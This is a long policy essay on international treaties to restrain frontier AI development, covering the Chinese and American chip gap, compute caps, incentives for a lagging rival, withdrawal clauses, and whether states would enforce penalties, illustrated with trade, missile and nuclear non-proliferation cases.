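Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 to Nvidia's 5.9 million, and that Huawei's chips are also much weaker. By these estimates, Huawei's output would have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022, and Nvidia's would have that of 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much computing power.

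The main bottleneck for Chinese AI chipmakers is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Chinese companies stockpiled foreign memory before American export controls took effect in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times as much memory as Huawei could get at home would raise that to only about 11 percent.

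The gap is unlikely to close soon. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030. Huawei is more optimistic. It says it has found a way to make far better chips without ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, but it promises its 1.4-nanometer chips by 2031, three years after TSMC's date for the same product (Fortune, 2026). China's data centers are smaller too. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate from satellite images that one of the largest, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of 81,000 H100s. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, in Tennessee.

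These comparisons suggest that China would have trouble winning a race. But China has enough chips to break a treaty's limit on training, which matters more if the treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence. The MIRI draft caps training at 10^24 operations. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second. If the chips in Inner Mongolia ran at 30 percent of their theoretical speed, they would reach the cap in about half a day. All the chips Huawei will make in 2026, running together at 30 percent of their theoretical speed, would need about six weeks to perform 10^27 operations, a hundred times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

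Huawei's chips would do worse than this in practice. Half of its 2026 output is a version designed for running models, with slower memory. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, it had to go back to Nvidia's, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. But even at a tenth of the speed, the site in Inner Mongolia would reach MIRI's cap in about five days. By 2030, on Epoch AI's optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could be making 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, or between half and four fifths of Nvidia's 2026 output.

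The threat to withhold chips has also lost some of its force. Montreal's trade ban worked without having to be carried out, so countries outside the treaty had no need to prepare for losing the trade. Years of American export controls, by contrast, have pushed China to build its own chip industry. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reports that Huawei and a smaller Chinese rival, Cambricon, are set to dominate China's market for AI servers while Nvidia retreats. The more China spends on its own industry, the less it gains from a promise to lift the restrictions. For now, though, the shortage of memory and chipmaking machines gives Washington something to offer.

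The agreement would therefore need the United States and China from the start, and the countries that control the chip supply chain, including Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. MIRI would also include any country that already has a very large number of chips. Denying chips to the other countries looks adequate as long as a dangerous project needs a great many of them. If the number needed fell by a factor of three each year, as it has for training a model of a given capability, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 1,200 in four years. A small country could already own that many. MIRI proposes banning research that makes training more efficient, but inspectors would find it hard to verify compliance.

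### Paying a rival in technology

The United States could also offer China benefits in return for joining. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the country that is behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. The paper's example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries gave up the right to nuclear weapons in return for a promise of access to civilian nuclear technology.

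In the model, two states decide in each period whether to pay for research. Research may produce a discovery, and it may also cause an accident that hurts both states. A discovery brings a steady income, which the states split equally if both have the discovery and which otherwise goes entirely to the one that has it. Each new discovery at the frontier might be transformative AI, which ends the race, rewards the winner in every later period and penalizes the loser. Neither state knows how close transformative AI is.

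Under the pact, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so its lead never changes. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts doing research, both race from then on. The laggard gives up its chance of coming first but gets a growing stock of technology without paying for the research. Both states suffer fewer accidents because only one is experimenting.

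Whether the pact holds can depend on how far ahead the leader is. In one example, a state gains 0.9 per period from a discovery it alone has, and research lowers its payoff by 1. Winning the race raises its payoff by 1 per period, and losing lowers it by 4. Both states prefer the pact if the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the leader is one ahead, the laggard races because its chance of winning is good enough. If the leader is three or more ahead, it keeps its discoveries to itself because the laggard is unlikely to catch up. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

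Lower stakes make the deal harder to reach in this example. If the penalty for losing were 1 instead of 4, the laggard would accept the pact at any distance, but the leader would never share, because it would have less to fear from a race. The pact also fails if ordinary advances in AI are so profitable that neither side will give them up. That may be its main weakness in practice, since companies and armies can already make good use of AI that is far from transformative.

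Sharing technology with a laggard sometimes works better than paying it not to race. A laggard that accepted cash would fall further behind every year, until the leader could stop paying without fearing a race. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the cash. Shared technology keeps it close enough to start racing again, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. Canada's crews gave the other parties to the fur seal treaty the same kind of reason, because they could resume hunting.

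This reasoning casts doubt on one of the benefits MIRI offers, which is time on the coalition's supervised clusters for countries that give up their own chips. If the coalition later cut off one of these countries, that country would have no chips left to race with. A small country that could never have raced loses little by accepting, but China would be giving up its only means of making the others keep to the deal.

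Stafford and Trager find that the pact can survive without perfect monitoring. Even if the laggard can do research in secret, it may choose not to when transformative AI is probably far off, or when an accident is likely to expose it. If the leader can hide its discoveries, the two can agree on a fixed schedule of transfers. But a leader that has made no discoveries may have nothing to hand over when a transfer is due, and the laggard will end the pact because it can't tell this from cheating.

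The history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives the model some support. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, and nine have. The first Soviet-American draft only banned the spread of the weapons. The two governments added guarantees of access to civilian technology after objections from other countries, several of which were thought capable of building a bomb within a decade. But the scholar Dane Swango argues that the treaty was not a bargain of this kind, because the United States had made no commitment to help states that renounced nuclear weapons and was willing to share technology with some that stayed outside the treaty. Some studies also find that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek a bomb, though one of them finds that joining the treaty made countries less likely to start seeking one.

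The pact has a serious gap as a design for AI restraint because the leader keeps going until it reaches transformative AI, and the laggard's promise ensures that the leader gets there first. The number of dangerous projects falls from two to one, which helps a lot if each project is moderately risky but very little if each would probably be fatal. China would also have to accept second place permanently, and Salib expects it to refuse.

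A pact that limited both countries could still use shared technology as the incentive, but in Gan's model sharing shortens the response window, because a follower that learns from the leader catches up sooner. The leader must also be able to stop sharing. If Kokotajlo is right that China already copies much of its progress from American companies, the United States has less knowledge to withhold than the model assumes. It can withhold chips more easily, but it can't take back those it has delivered.

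### Leaving the agreement

Governments will also want to know how they can leave an agreement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at eight earlier agreements on weapons and the environment and found that none specified when its purpose would be fulfilled and the limits could end, though most have a rule for members that want to leave early.

| Treaty | Duration | Notice required | What happened |
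|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | about 14 years, then until a member gives notice | two years | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | unlimited | six months | the United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | unlimited | three months | nobody left, but the Soviet Union cheated |
| New START (2010) | ten years, plus up to five | three months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023; the treaty expired in 2026 |
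| Paris Agreement (2015) | unlimited | one year, after the first three years | the United States left twice |

An expiry date reassures states that fear a permanent commitment, and nobody can dispute whether it has arrived. But it weakens compliance as it approaches, because a rival's threat to resume racing does not deter a breach if racing is about to resume anyway. A government that expects its rival to cheat in the last month also has less reason to comply in the month before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month.

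The prospect of renewal can keep states complying as an agreement's end date approaches. In a repeated game, uncertainty about renewal reduces the weight a state gives to the future, just as impatience does. With Gan's payoffs, a very patient state would still comply near the end if it saw at least a 32 percent chance of renewal each time the agreement came up. In an assurance game, an end date doesn't undermine compliance as long as each side trusts the other to comply until then.

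Finke points out that developers who expected the limits to lapse would spend the last years preparing to expand, and that lobbyists would concentrate on the renewal decision. He recommends limiting compute for five years while a new organization works out when it would be safe to relax the limit. The conditions for relaxing it would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the members could not agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the limit by two years or let the agreement end.

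The rule for what happens when members disagree will determine who has more bargaining power. If an extension needs everyone's consent, a government that expects to do well in a race can threaten to let the limits lapse unless it gets concessions. If the limits instead stay until everyone agrees to lift them, whoever gains from the freeze has the advantage. Five years is also far longer than the 19 months the agreement holds in Gan's main example, so members would have to improve their monitoring or stop adding chips well before the first review.

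Finke would let a member withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. He imagines a country outside the treaty that suddenly acquires enough chips for a frontier training run and starts building a data center. The fastest construction of such a site so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice at once would be free to respond by the time the data center was finished.

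The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal to protect the other members from the one that leaves. The length of the notice may matter less than whether the departing state keeps to the limits during that time. If it does, the others can resume development on the day it leaves, so it gains no head start. A longer notice period helps them only if someone disables the departing state's chips. The draft leaves that mainly to the departing state, much as Kyoto relied on violators to impose their own penalty.

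Members could make leaving expensive in advance. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* proposes a fund that countries pay into when they join and that refunds them according to how much they cut their emissions. A country that leaves gives up its refunds, so nobody has to collect a penalty from it. For AI, no government would pay a deposit large enough to remove the incentive to break out. With Gan's payoffs, the deposit would have to be worth 0.7 to cancel the gain from an unanswered breakout, on a scale where a country's survival is worth 1. A smaller deposit could still discourage a member from leaving over an ordinary dispute about the terms.

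Some governments would refuse to join a treaty that forbade withdrawal, and Finke expects that a member with too little freedom to change its mind would be more likely to break the rules. An open withdrawal at least warns the other members, unlike the Soviet Union's secret breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. Even so, he would leave out the withdrawal clause if no country outside the treaty had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. If an outside country does have that chance, any member that wants to leave can cite it as the reason.

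## Will anyone carry out the punishment?

Even if inspectors find a breach in time, the states that could respond may decide that responding would hurt them too much. This problem affects enforcement by a council as well as retaliation by the injured party, because a council has no army or market of its own and must ask its members to use theirs. Each member can also hope that another will bear the loss.

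Barrett argues that punishments typically become less credible as they become more severe, so a harsher threat may not help. One reason is that the punisher's losses tend to grow with the violator's. Suppose the punisher loses k for each unit of loss it inflicts and gains B by stopping the breach. It will inflict a loss of F only if kF is no more than B, so the largest credible penalty is B/k.

With Gan's payoffs, B is 1.5 for a victim that would otherwise have to race. To deter a violator that escapes punishment half the time, the penalty has to be at least 1.4.

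| Punisher's loss per unit inflicted (k) | Largest credible penalty | Enough to deter? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.0 | Yes |
| 1 | 1.5 | Barely |
| 2 | 0.75 | No |

B also falls if the violator already has what it wanted, because punishment then achieves little beyond warning others.

### Steel tariffs and Florida oranges

In March 2002 the United States put tariffs of up to 30 percent on imported steel. The European Union and others complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). A panel ruled against the United States, and in November 2003 an appeals panel agreed, but the tariffs stayed. WTO rules then allowed the EU to impose tariffs to offset the damage. The EU had drawn up a list of American goods worth about $2.2 billion, including citrus fruit from Florida, the state that had decided the 2000 presidential election. President George W. Bush, who faced reelection in less than a year,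 lifted the steel tariffs in early December, shortly before the European tariffs were due to start.

The threat worked partly because k was low. Europeans could buy their oranges from Spain or Brazil, while Florida's growers would have lost a large market. The rulings also made it hard for Washington to treat the European tariffs as an attack that justified retaliation. Barrett points out that neither side ever considered leaving the WTO, because its members had cut their trade barriers so far and could deny those lower barriers to a country that left.

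Barrett's main explanation is that trade is bilateral. The EU can close its market to American oranges and keep trading with everyone else. A stable climate is a public good, so no country can withhold it from a violator alone. If the members of a climate treaty respond to a violation by polluting more, they harm themselves and every state that complied, which is why large groups in Barrett's theory would rather forgive a violator than punish it. A threat to resume an AI race has the same defect, since the race endangers everyone. Trade in chips and access to markets are bilateral, so withholding them is closer to the steel case.

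Bilateral penalties can still divide the states that have to impose them. The Kyoto Protocol let its members bar a violator from trading emission permits, but Barrett doubts they would have done so in some important cases. Barring a large seller would have raised the price of permits and hurt the countries that bought them, and barring a large buyer would have hurt the sellers. If a coalition stopped selling AI chips to China, the countries that make chips and chipmaking machines would lose sales, while other buyers might get their chips sooner. These countries would probably disagree about how serious a breach had to be to justify stopping sales.

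Enforcement in the steel dispute was slow, however. The United States kept its tariffs for more than 20 months, and WTO rules did not make it compensate foreign steelmakers for that time. Barrett suspects that this delay made breaking the rules worthwhile. In Gan's example, a secret AI program that starts on the first day of a pause needs only 12 months to succeed.

A powerful state can also stop a tribunal from hearing cases. The United States blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeals body until, in December 2019, it had too few members to hear cases. After that, a government that lost before a panel could stall the case by appealing to a body that could not meet.

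### Leaving the missile treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 had no outside judge. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Its inspections ended in 2001, and each side then relied on its own intelligence services.

According to American intelligence officials, Russia began flight-testing a forbidden cruise missile, the 9M729, in the late 2000s. It fired the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and over less than 500 kilometers from a mobile launcher. Each kind of test looked legal by itself, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile of forbidden range. Russia denied this, said the missile could fly only 480 kilometers, and accused the United States of violations of its own.

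| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2000s | Russia begins flight tests, by the American account |
| May 2013 | The United States raises the matter with Russia in private |
| July 2014 | The United States publicly finds Russia in violation |
| Early 2017 | American officials report that Russia has deployed the missile |
| October 2018 | Donald Trump announces that the United States will leave |
| February 2019 | The United States gives six months' notice |
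| August 2, 2019 | The treaty ends |

The treaty lasted about a decade after the first alleged breach and five years after the public finding. In those five years the United States kept to the ban while Russia put the missile into service. By early 2019, according to press reports citing Western officials, Russia had four battalions with nearly 100 missiles. The United States tested a missile of the banned class two weeks after the treaty ended, but its army did not receive a launcher until late 2022.

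Washington had reasons to wait. Its main response under the treaty was to leave, which would free Russia to deploy the missile openly. European allies within the missile's range preferred to save the treaty. Threatening to end an agreement also does little to deter a state that would not much mind losing it, and Vladimir Putin had complained since 2007 that the ban bound Russia while countries near it built such missiles.

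The delay might have been shorter if the stakes had been higher. The United States had similar missiles on ships and aircraft, so the Russian weapon did not threaten to give Russia a decisive lead. A government facing a possible AI breakout would have more reason to hurry. But about half of the delay came before the United States had publicly accused Russia of anything, and an AI breach might also consist of steps that each look legal.

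### Iraq: a defeated country

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives outsiders a larger role. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects, its board can report a violator to the UN Security Council, and the Council may impose sanctions or authorize force.

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors visited the sites that Iraq had declared and found nothing wrong, while Iraq worked secretly on enriching uranium for a bomb. After an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the Security Council made the ceasefire conditional on Iraq giving up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs, and it let inspectors search anywhere. In June 1991, with the help of American intelligence, inspectors caught trucks carrying away enrichment equipment. Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads. The inspectors later supervised the destruction of the main nuclear facilities.

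The Council maintained the almost complete trade ban it had imposed over Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for four days in December 1998 without a new vote by the Council. American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991, so enforcement succeeded on the narrow question of nuclear weapons.

It succeeded under unusually good conditions. Iraq had just lost a war, the coalition's forces were already in the region, and at first no permanent member of the Council wanted to protect Saddam Hussein. Enforcement also went on too long. The sanctions lasted until 2003 and did great harm to Iraqi civilians. After failing to win the Council's approval, the United States and Britain invaded that year to remove weapons that Iraq no longer had. A government would have reason to consider this history when deciding whether to join an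 AI agreement with a strong enforcer.

### North Korea: a country that could hit back

IAEA inspectors noticed in 1992 that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their chemical samples. When they asked to see two suspected waste sites, the government refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which only called on the country to cooperate.

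In June 1994 the United States considered bombing the reactor complex at Yongbyon. North Korea probably had no usable bomb, but it had thousands of guns within range of Seoul. American commanders estimated that a war would kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops in its first 90 days. Washington chose a deal instead, under which North Korea froze its reactors in return for fuel oil and the promise of two new, safer reactors.

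That deal collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the treaty in January 2003. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Council again a month later. China opposed action, and the Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year of North Korea's first nuclear test. The Council greatly tightened the sanctions in 2016 and 2017, but by then North Korea had a growing arsenal. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated the arsenal at about 50 warheads in 2025.

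Even the sanctions have lost some of their support. In March 2024 a Russian veto ended the UN's monitoring of them, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026). Russia had voted for the sanctions, but its interests had changed. American and South Korean officials said that by the time of the veto it was receiving North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine.

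### Iran: force without verification

Iran accepted limits on enrichment and close inspection in 2015 in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018, although inspectors had found Iran in compliance, and Iran then gradually exceeded the limits. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short step from the 90 percent used in weapons. The head of the IAEA has said this could be enough for up to ten bombs, though Iran denies wanting any (ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026)).

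On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations over uranium traces at undeclared sites, which Western officials suspect date from a weapons program that ended in 2003. Israel attacked the next day (Geo News, *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral*, 2026), and the United States joined in nine days later. Both acted without the UN Security Council's authorization. They feared what Iran could do with its enriched uranium, which was not the main subject of the board's finding.

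The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be operating. Inspectors also lost most of their access, because Iran suspended cooperation the following month. In November 2026 the agency still had not visited the bombed sites and could not account for the highly enriched uranium (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). In the previous quarter it had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant. It had never inspected another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, that Iran declared in 2025 (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The United States was offering up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear program, although Trump had repeatedly claimed to have obliterated the country's nuclear capabilities (Scripps News, *US offers millions for information on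 Iran's nuclear program*, 2026).

Further attacks did not restore inspections. Israel and the United States attacked again on February 28, 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and American bases. After a ceasefire in April, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June that gave them 60 days to agree on the nuclear program and sanctions. The deadline passed without a deal, according to Xinhua's *Iran's atomic chief says nuclear talks not authorized by supreme leader* (2026), and by September the two countries were exchanging strikes again. In November, Iran told the IAEA that discussions on monitoring could not proceed while it faced military threats, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

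The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council on September 9, 2026, for the first time in 20 years. Twenty-three members voted in favor, and Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) says the Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China have vetoes.

| | Who detected the breach | Who decided on a response | Who punished, and how | Result |
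|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq after 1991 | UN and IAEA inspectors, with American intelligence | the Security Council; later the United States and Britain | all UN members, with a trade ban; the United States and Britain, with bombing and invasion | No bomb, but a war over weapons that no longer existed |
| North Korea | IAEA inspectors and American intelligence | the Security Council, three years after the withdrawal | UN members, with sanctions; nobody used force | About 50 warheads |
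| Iran | an opposition group, then IAEA inspectors | the Security Council from 2006; Israel and the United States in 2025 and 2026 | UN members, with sanctions; Israel and the United States, with airstrikes | Damaged plants, missing uranium and few inspections |

In all three cases, someone detected the problem years before the worst outcome, so detection was not the main failure after 1991. Whether anyone used force seems to have depended more on how badly the target could retaliate than on how advanced its program was. Three cases are too few to establish this, and the governments also differed in how threatened they felt. But the pattern is a bad sign for an agreement that has to restrain nuclear powers.

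### How the veto works in practice

The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force. Any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) can therefore veto its own punishment. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows the same five countries to have nuclear weapons, so its enforcers have never had to take nuclear weapons away from a great power. An AI agreement would have to start with two of the five, the United States and China.

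The veto also protects a great power's friends. In June 2026 China and Russia tried to stop the Council from holding a meeting about sanctions on Iran. Eleven members voted for the meeting, China and Russia voted against it, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The meeting went ahead because the veto does not apply to procedural votes (United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*). In September the United States asked the Council to extend the mandate of a panel of experts that would monitor the sanctions. The members split the same way, but the proposal failed because the veto applied.

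Since 2022, the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any veto, but it cannot overturn one. At the meeting on October 1, China's delegate blamed the deadlock on the United States, which had left the 2015 deal and then attacked Iran during negotiations (Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026)). China has its own reasons to protect Iran, but the complaint has some force. When a state abandons an agreement and later punishes the other side for exceeding the agreement's limits, other states can more easily refuse to help.

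Diplomats had tried to get around the veto in the 2015 Iran deal by reversing the default. If a party complained of serious violations, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep the relief in place. The United States, Britain or France could veto such a vote, so Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions returned on September 27.

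Russia and China then refused to accept that the snapback had taken effect. The Council never approved the members of the sanctions' expert panel, and the vetoes in September 2026 ended the attempt to extend its mandate. Associated Press reports that France, Germany, Britain and the United States might set up their own monitoring team, as a group of countries did for North Korea. Under the snapback, Russia and China could not block the sanctions, but they could still decline to help carry them out.

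An AI treaty could use the same device, with penalties that begin automatically once inspectors find a violation. The penalties would be most reliable if they required no further action from the states that objected. A chip that locks when it misses an update meets this condition better than a trade ban, which customs officers in every country have to apply. The version of MIRI's treaty in which a council of 15 decides by majority has the same weakness as the snapback. If China were outvoted, it could not block the finding, but it could keep trading with the violator, and if China were itself the violator, it would not bomb its own data centers.

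A council without a veto may also lack legitimacy among the countries outside it. Barrett recalls that when Britain brought climate change before the Security Council, many countries without a seat were angry because they thought the subject belonged in the General Assembly, where every country has a vote. Smaller states might object more strongly to a council that could order the bombing of a data center.

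### Would frightened leaders enforce the limits?

Leaders might, however, behave differently if they believed that a breach could end in human extinction. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) writes that an agreement to restrain AI probably needs credible deterrence, including military force in extreme cases, and that leaders might be unwilling to commit to it. (Peter Barnett is a researcher at MIRI, not the economist Scott Barrett.) But he adds that leaders concerned enough to restrain their own AI development would probably also be concerned enough to enforce the limits on others.

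This is partly right, since Israel and the United States considered an Iranian bomb dangerous enough to go to war over, and neither waited for the Council. Fear also raises B, the gain from stopping a breach, and so makes larger penalties credible.

Attacking a nuclear power is much riskier than signing an agreement. Suppose that a leader values everything the country could lose at 100, that mutual restraint costs the country 5 in lost growth, and that the agreement removes the danger from AI entirely. The leader will sign if they think unrestrained AI has more than a 5 percent chance of destroying everything. Suppose also that a strike on a rival's project is sure to stop it but has a 20 percent chance of starting a war that destroys everything. The leader will order the strike only if they think the project is more than 20 percent likely to destroy everything. If the strike has only a 50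 percent chance of stopping the project, that threshold rises to 33 percent. These numbers are invented, but the gap between the thresholds for signing and striking does not depend on the exact values. A leader who puts the danger at 10 percent would restrain the country's own companies but would not strike a great power that broke the agreement.

Barnett's reply is more convincing for sanctions. If sanctions cost the punisher 2 and have a 50 percent chance of stopping the project, a leader would impose them if they thought the danger was above 4 percent, so anyone frightened enough to sign would also be frightened enough to impose them. But sanctions work slowly, and if they had only a 10 percent chance of stopping a breakout in time, the threshold would go back to 20 percent.

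Governments have sometimes accepted economic losses to sanction a great power. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves and gradually gave up most Russian oil and gas, despite higher energy prices at home. They did not send troops to fight, and the war continued. China would be harder to sanction. In April 2025 the United States raised tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145 percent. China responded with high tariffs and restrictions on rare-earth exports, and about five weeks later the United States cut its rate to 30 percent. That was an ordinary trade dispute, though, and a government might accept greater losses to prevent a catastrophe.

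Barnett's reply supports only punishments that stop the violator's project. Fear weakens the threat to resume the race, as Gan's model shows.

Signing doesn't prove that a leader is afraid, either. A government that is behind may sign to slow the frontrunner, and one that expects others to enforce the treaty may sign because membership demands little of it. The leader who signs may also be out of office when someone breaks the treaty. The United States joined the Iran deal under one president and left it under the next. Leaders who fear superintelligence in general may still let a particular project go ahead, as they do in Kokotajlo's example.

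Enforcement may also become harder, since Barnett expects societies to depend more on AI and AI companies to gain political influence. He warns that a direct conflict between the United States and China could entirely prevent cooperation on AI and put both under more pressure to build it. A strike meant to enforce the limits could start such a conflict.

Barnett considers weak deterrence reversible, because governments can decide to take enforcement more seriously, but he thinks creating a catastrophically dangerous model is almost impossible to undo. Training one might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a small disk, and developers make many copies during training. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival that they have deleted every copy.

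This makes a late strike even less useful than it was in Iran. Bombing the enrichment plants there left a stock of uranium unaccounted for, but uranium can't be copied as a model can. A state whose data center had been destroyed could keep copies of its finished model in several hidden places, and would have strong reason to expel the inspectors who might find them. Enforcers would have to act during training, when the evidence was weakest and the violator could most easily claim to be doing something else.

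### Signs of what governments would do

How much governments give up for restraint would be evidence of their willingness to punish. In the example above, a leader who gives up 5 for restraint shows only that they put the danger above 5 percent. If the country gave up 30 for the same agreement, its leader would have to put the danger above 30 percent, which is enough to justify the riskier strike if that strike is sure to work. An agreement that let both countries keep their best models and postponed only projects they did not yet want would be weak evidence. If Washington or Beijing shut down training that its own companies and armed forces badly wanted, Barnett's reply would look much stronger.

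Penalties that a government imposes for other reasons are poor evidence that it would punish violations of an AI agreement. American restrictions on chip sales to China cost Nvidia money, but they also protect the American lead, so they would make sense even to a government with no fear of AI. The evidence would be stronger if Washington penalized an American company or a close ally for exceeding an agreed limit, or if China cut off a friendly country that was hosting a forbidden project.

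The doubters would gain support if a government learned of a possible breach and kept quiet to protect a trade deal or a summit. Whistleblowers or later investigations might reveal such a decision. Repeated waivers and a habit of calling every violation technical would also support their view. So would a treaty whose members had never agreed on who would lose what under each penalty, because they would have to settle that after a breach, when they had little time left to respond.

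Small breaches would be the first test of whether countries will punish violations. Over a few years of an agreement, inspectors would probably find some unregistered chips or a training run slightly over the limit in the United States or China. If the other country imposed a modest penalty that also did it some harm, and kept the penalty in place after a change of government, its larger threats would become more believable, though it would still be unclear whether it would risk a war. If it let several of these breaches pass, its rival would have good reason to expect it to let a larger one pass too.
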